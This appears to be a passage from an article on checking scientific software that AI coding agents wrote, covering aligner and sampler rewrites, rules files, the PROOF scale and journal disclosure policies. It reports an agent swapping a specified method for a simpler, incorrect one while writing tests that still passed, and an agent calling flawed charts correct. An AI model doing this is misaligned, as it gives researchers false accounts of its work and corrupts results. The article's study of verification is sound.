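The agent reached about 90% agreement and then stalled. Several bugs overlapped, so fixing one could make the results worse until the agent had fixed the others. Each time the score fell, the agent undid its repair. The team then let it add debugging output to STAR so it could follow individual reads through both programs and find the step where they diverged. One recurring mistake was writing ">=" where STAR has ">", which changed the result only occasionally.

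The team also added a rule to the agent's standing instructions that it should keep going through temporary setbacks. The rule contradicts the common advice to fix every failing test before moving on, but it was reasonable here because the comparison with STAR would eventually show whether continuing had worked.

On 10,000 yeast reads, agreement reached 99.815% for single reads and 99.883% for paired reads, after the team excluded cases where STAR chooses at random between equally good positions. At the paired-read rate, a human dataset of 186 million reads, the size Ewels used to test RustQC, would contain about 220,000 disagreements. These might do little harm if they were scattered across the genome, but could change a study's conclusions if they were concentrated in a few genes.

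The 99.8% agreement between the programs also covers only five properties of each read, such as its position. Trials in nf-core/rnaseq, a popular analysis pipeline, exposed errors elsewhere in the output. One error added 33 to every quality score, which doubled the reported average quality. Another left out fields that a later program needed to estimate gene activity accurately. A scientist who knew only the agreement rate might have trusted the output despite these errors.

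### Plausible statistics

Marketing researchers use bayesm to estimate, for example, how strongly price affects customers' choices. Its programs, called samplers, produce thousands of random draws from the range of plausible values for each quantity. Two correct samplers can therefore give different draws. Bai and Ho, who had GPT-5.2 rewrite the package, required the averages to be close instead:

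|new mean − original mean| ÷ original standard deviation ≤ 0.25

The standard deviation measures how spread out the draws are. The basic rewrite met this criterion in every reported comparison and ran at least 2.3 times as fast as the original on the main test. Bai and Ho gave little guidance and often prompted the agent with just "continue".

The agents then added new sampling methods and a version of a related package, bayesm.HART. Both extensions produced plausible results, and both were defective.

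The new samplers should take large steps when a quantity has a wide range of plausible values and small steps when the range is narrow. The code did the opposite because it used one divided by the variance where it needed the variance. The error didn't show in the first comparison because every quantity in that model had a similar spread, and the sampler's automatic adjustment of its overall step size cancelled the error. In another model, one quantity had a range about nine times as wide as the others, and its draws barely moved.

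A second defect biased a quantity that the comparison of averages did not catch. Bai and Ho found it with simulation-based calibration. This method picks a "true" value from the model's starting assumptions, simulates data from it, runs the sampler on those data, and counts how many of the L draws fall below the true value. That count is the rank. If the sampler is correct and the draws are independent, every rank is equally likely:

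P(rank = k) = 1 ÷ (L + 1), for k = 0, 1, …, L

Over hundreds of repetitions, the ranks from the faulty sampler were skewed toward one end. After the repair, they were evenly distributed, as they should be.

Calibration is especially useful for new methods because it needs no older program to compare with. But it tests only whether the sampler matches the simulation. If an agent misread the model and put the same mistake in both, the ranks could still be uniform.

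The bayesm.HART extension shows that a good summary statistic can hide a fault. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.991 with the original's, yet 11 of its 14 coefficients failed the 0.25 limit, and one was off by 1.2 standard deviations. Correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, so it would be 1 even if every prediction were too low by the same amount. The agents had used one fixed constant where the original adapts to the scale of each coefficient.

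Based on this experience, a lab could adopt a rule to run simulation-based calibration on every new sampler and save the ranks. A reviewer could then inspect the ranks without relying on the agent's assessment.

### Passing tests and unreadable charts

Ferguson also used Claude Code to write svb, a library that compresses the numbers recorded by some DNA sequencers. The agent repeatedly replaced the specified method with a simpler, incorrect one and wrote tests that passed anyway. Tests that programmers write for their own code often mislead in a similar way. Ferguson caught the errors by reading the code after each round of changes.

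An outside reference helped here too, because svb has to exchange data with an existing library. If svb only compressed and restored its own data, matching mistakes in the two steps could cancel out. Such mistakes would show up when the other library tried to read data that svb had compressed.

Kuva, which draws scientific charts, has no such reference. The agent would report that a chart looked right when its labels overlapped or an axis was wrong. Ferguson's test suite therefore draws more than 900 charts, and a person looks at every one before a release. Newer models may be better at judging images, so some of this work may become unnecessary.

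A faulty test can also lead an agent to change good code. In the HelixForge project, an audit raised a false alarm because of how it sampled the data, and the agents responded by editing the main program. Sion and April's agent handled invalid tests better, but a reviewer can't assume that every agent will.

The MHCflurry team had Claude Code and Codex take turns writing and reviewing code, and reported that the two models caught different errors. This is weak evidence for using two models, since there was no comparison group and people still did much of the checking. The team also found that the agents' reviews sometimes led to unnecessary code, which introduced more bugs.

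### Rules for scientific agents

Matsen Group's *Writing scientific code using agents* includes part of a biology laboratory's own CLAUDE.md file. The file's main rule is "Fail-Fast, No Fallbacks". If a program can't find the statistical model a user asked for, it must stop with a clear message instead of using the first model available.

Web servers usually need to keep running when something goes wrong, and agents tend to carry this habit into scientific code. In an analysis, a silent substitution can produce a believable but wrong result. A rule to stop instead is useful because it corrects the habit. It can also make later tests more informative, since a program that stops is easier to notice than one that continues with the wrong model.

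Two of the eight projects adopted similar rules after having problems. HelixForge's early code mishandled overlapping mutations and produced plausible but incorrect genomes, so its developers made the program stop whenever it could not make an edit safely. Ewels also had to push the agent to make errors visible. These experiences suggest the rule is sound, but nobody has measured how many errors it prevents.

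Another of the laboratory's rules encourages changes that break compatibility with older versions, because the project is a complete rewrite that no outside software depends on. The same rule would defeat the purpose of rustar-aligner, which scientists should be able to substitute for STAR without changing their commands. A reviewer therefore can't judge a rule without knowing who uses the software.

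The laboratory doesn't rely on rules alone. It suggests several ways to create a reference when no older program exists:

- Write a slow version with simple loops and compare its output with the fast version's.
- Work through a small part of the data with separate, readable code, check that code carefully, and compare the results.
- Find facts about the data that must hold, such as the number of sequences or the most mutations each can have, and make the program check them.

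An agent that writes both versions could still put the same misreading into each, so a person who knows the science should check the slow version, which is much easier to read.

Now that such good practice takes little effort with agents, Barba recommends characterisation tests, which record what trusted code currently does so that a later change can't alter it unnoticed. Barba values thirty such tests on the functions behind a paper's scientific claims more than 300 tests of trivial code. A researcher still has to confirm that the recorded behaviour is right, or the tests will preserve existing errors.

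### The PROOF ladder

*Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research*, by the astronomer Rory Barnes (November 2026), proposes a six-level scale called PROOF for research done with agents. The name stands for provenance, reproducibility, openness, oversight and falsifiability.

| Level | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| 1. Self-consistent | Files under version control, with tests that ideally cover at least 95% of the code |
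| 2. Published | Public data and a full statement of how the researchers used and controlled AI |
| 3. Reproducible | Instructions for regenerating the results, ideally exactly, which the authors have followed themselves |
| 4. Traceable | A public history from the raw data onward, including the prompts |
| 5. Regenerated | A new analysis with a different agent that gives results within published limits |
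| 6. Attested | Public confirmation from independent researchers that they regenerated the results with several agents |

The first four levels mainly establish where a result came from and whether someone can reproduce it. The faulty bayesm sampler could have met all four, because a program with reversed step sizes can give the same wrong answer on every run. Level 5 is more likely to expose such a mistake, because another agent must rebuild the analysis from the published description. It also requires published acceptable ranges for the results, which make a discrepancy harder to excuse afterwards.

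Barnes acknowledges, however, that even a Level 6 result may rest on corrupt observations, a conceptual misunderstanding or identical bugs. The scale is also untested, and Barnes's supporting software currently reaches only Level 3.

Barnes wants to keep the full transcript of prompts at Level 4 so that others can look for misconceptions in them. Barba considers this unmanageable for long sessions and prefers maintained tests and a written record of important decisions. The commands and their output are probably the most valuable part of a transcript for a reviewer.

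### What journals and institutes now ask

The *Journal of Open Source Software* (JOSS) publishes peer-reviewed papers about research software. It used to require "substantial scholarly effort", with a benchmark of about three months of a developer's time. *Preparing JOSS for a generative AI future* (Smith, 2026) explains that agents can now sometimes produce that much code in days or hours, so the journal instead looks for evidence of research value, thoughtful design and good open-source practice. Projects developed in private also need at least six months of public history before submission.

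If the software has users, six months in public gives them time to report faults. The new criteria are mainly for deciding which software deserves scholarly credit, so acceptance is weaker evidence that a particular result is correct. Reviewers do examine the software, and under JOSS's *Review checklist* a review is generally incomplete until they have ticked every box.

JOSS also requires authors to disclose which AI tools they used, where and for what. They must affirm that people reviewed, modified and validated all the AI-generated material and made the main design decisions. An incomplete or inaccurate disclosure can lead to rejection or a report to the author's institution. Reviewers may use AI for minor tasks such as checking grammar, but must form their own judgements.

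Ewels compared RustQC's output with the old tools' output instead of reviewing the code line by line, and so might have trouble making that statement about it. But those comparisons are probably better evidence than a careful reading, which could easily miss a ">=" that should be ">". The requirement makes more sense for software like svb, where reading the code caught what the agent's tests had missed.

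rOpenSci, an organisation that reviews scientific software written mainly in the language R, uses disclosure differently. rOpenSci's *Software Review in the Era of AI* (2026) asks authors to describe their use of AI, confirm that they have carefully reviewed the generated material, and link to any agents.md file with an account of how they used it. In one example, the authors say they aren't very proficient in the language C and had a model write most of that code. A reviewer might then pay particular attention to the tests for that part.

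This is a sensible use for a rules file in peer review, because it helps the reviewer decide where to look and doesn't have to serve as a reason to trust the code. But the effect isn't guaranteed. rOpenSci recognises that one reviewer might ignore AI-written tests while another examines them closely.

These organisations are concerned about reviewers' time because most reviewers are volunteers. rOpenSci doesn't want its reviewers to become a service for validating largely AI-generated software, and its editors may consider whether a package has enough human contribution to be worth reviewing. pyOpenSci, a similar organisation for Python, asks authors to submit only code that they understand, have tested and can maintain. Katz, Ahern and colleagues warn in *Research Software in an Age of AI-Assisted Development* that careless use of AI could produce plausible results faster than peer review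 can check them.

In July 2026, Britain's Software Sustainability Institute (renamed the Institute for Research Software that September) published Edmunds's guide for researchers, *Responsible use of AI in research software*. It asks them to review and test AI-generated code before sharing it, and to disclose the AI's role in the project's README and at the top of the relevant files. When they submit to a journal, they should also explain what human review the code received. They remain responsible for the code and its results.

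Making authors responsible for AI-generated code gives them a reason to check it but doesn't ensure that they can. Edmunds notes that researchers who know their subject well may not understand exactly what AI-generated code does, and that editors and reviewers may have the same difficulty. These researchers can still compare the code's output with that of an older program, a hand-worked example or simulated data with a known answer.

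Journals could therefore also ask authors to disclose what they compared the output with, which data they used, and which parts of the output they left out. For rustar-aligner's headline figure, that would be a comparison with STAR on five properties of each of 10,000 yeast reads. Someone planning to use its quality scores would then know to check them first.
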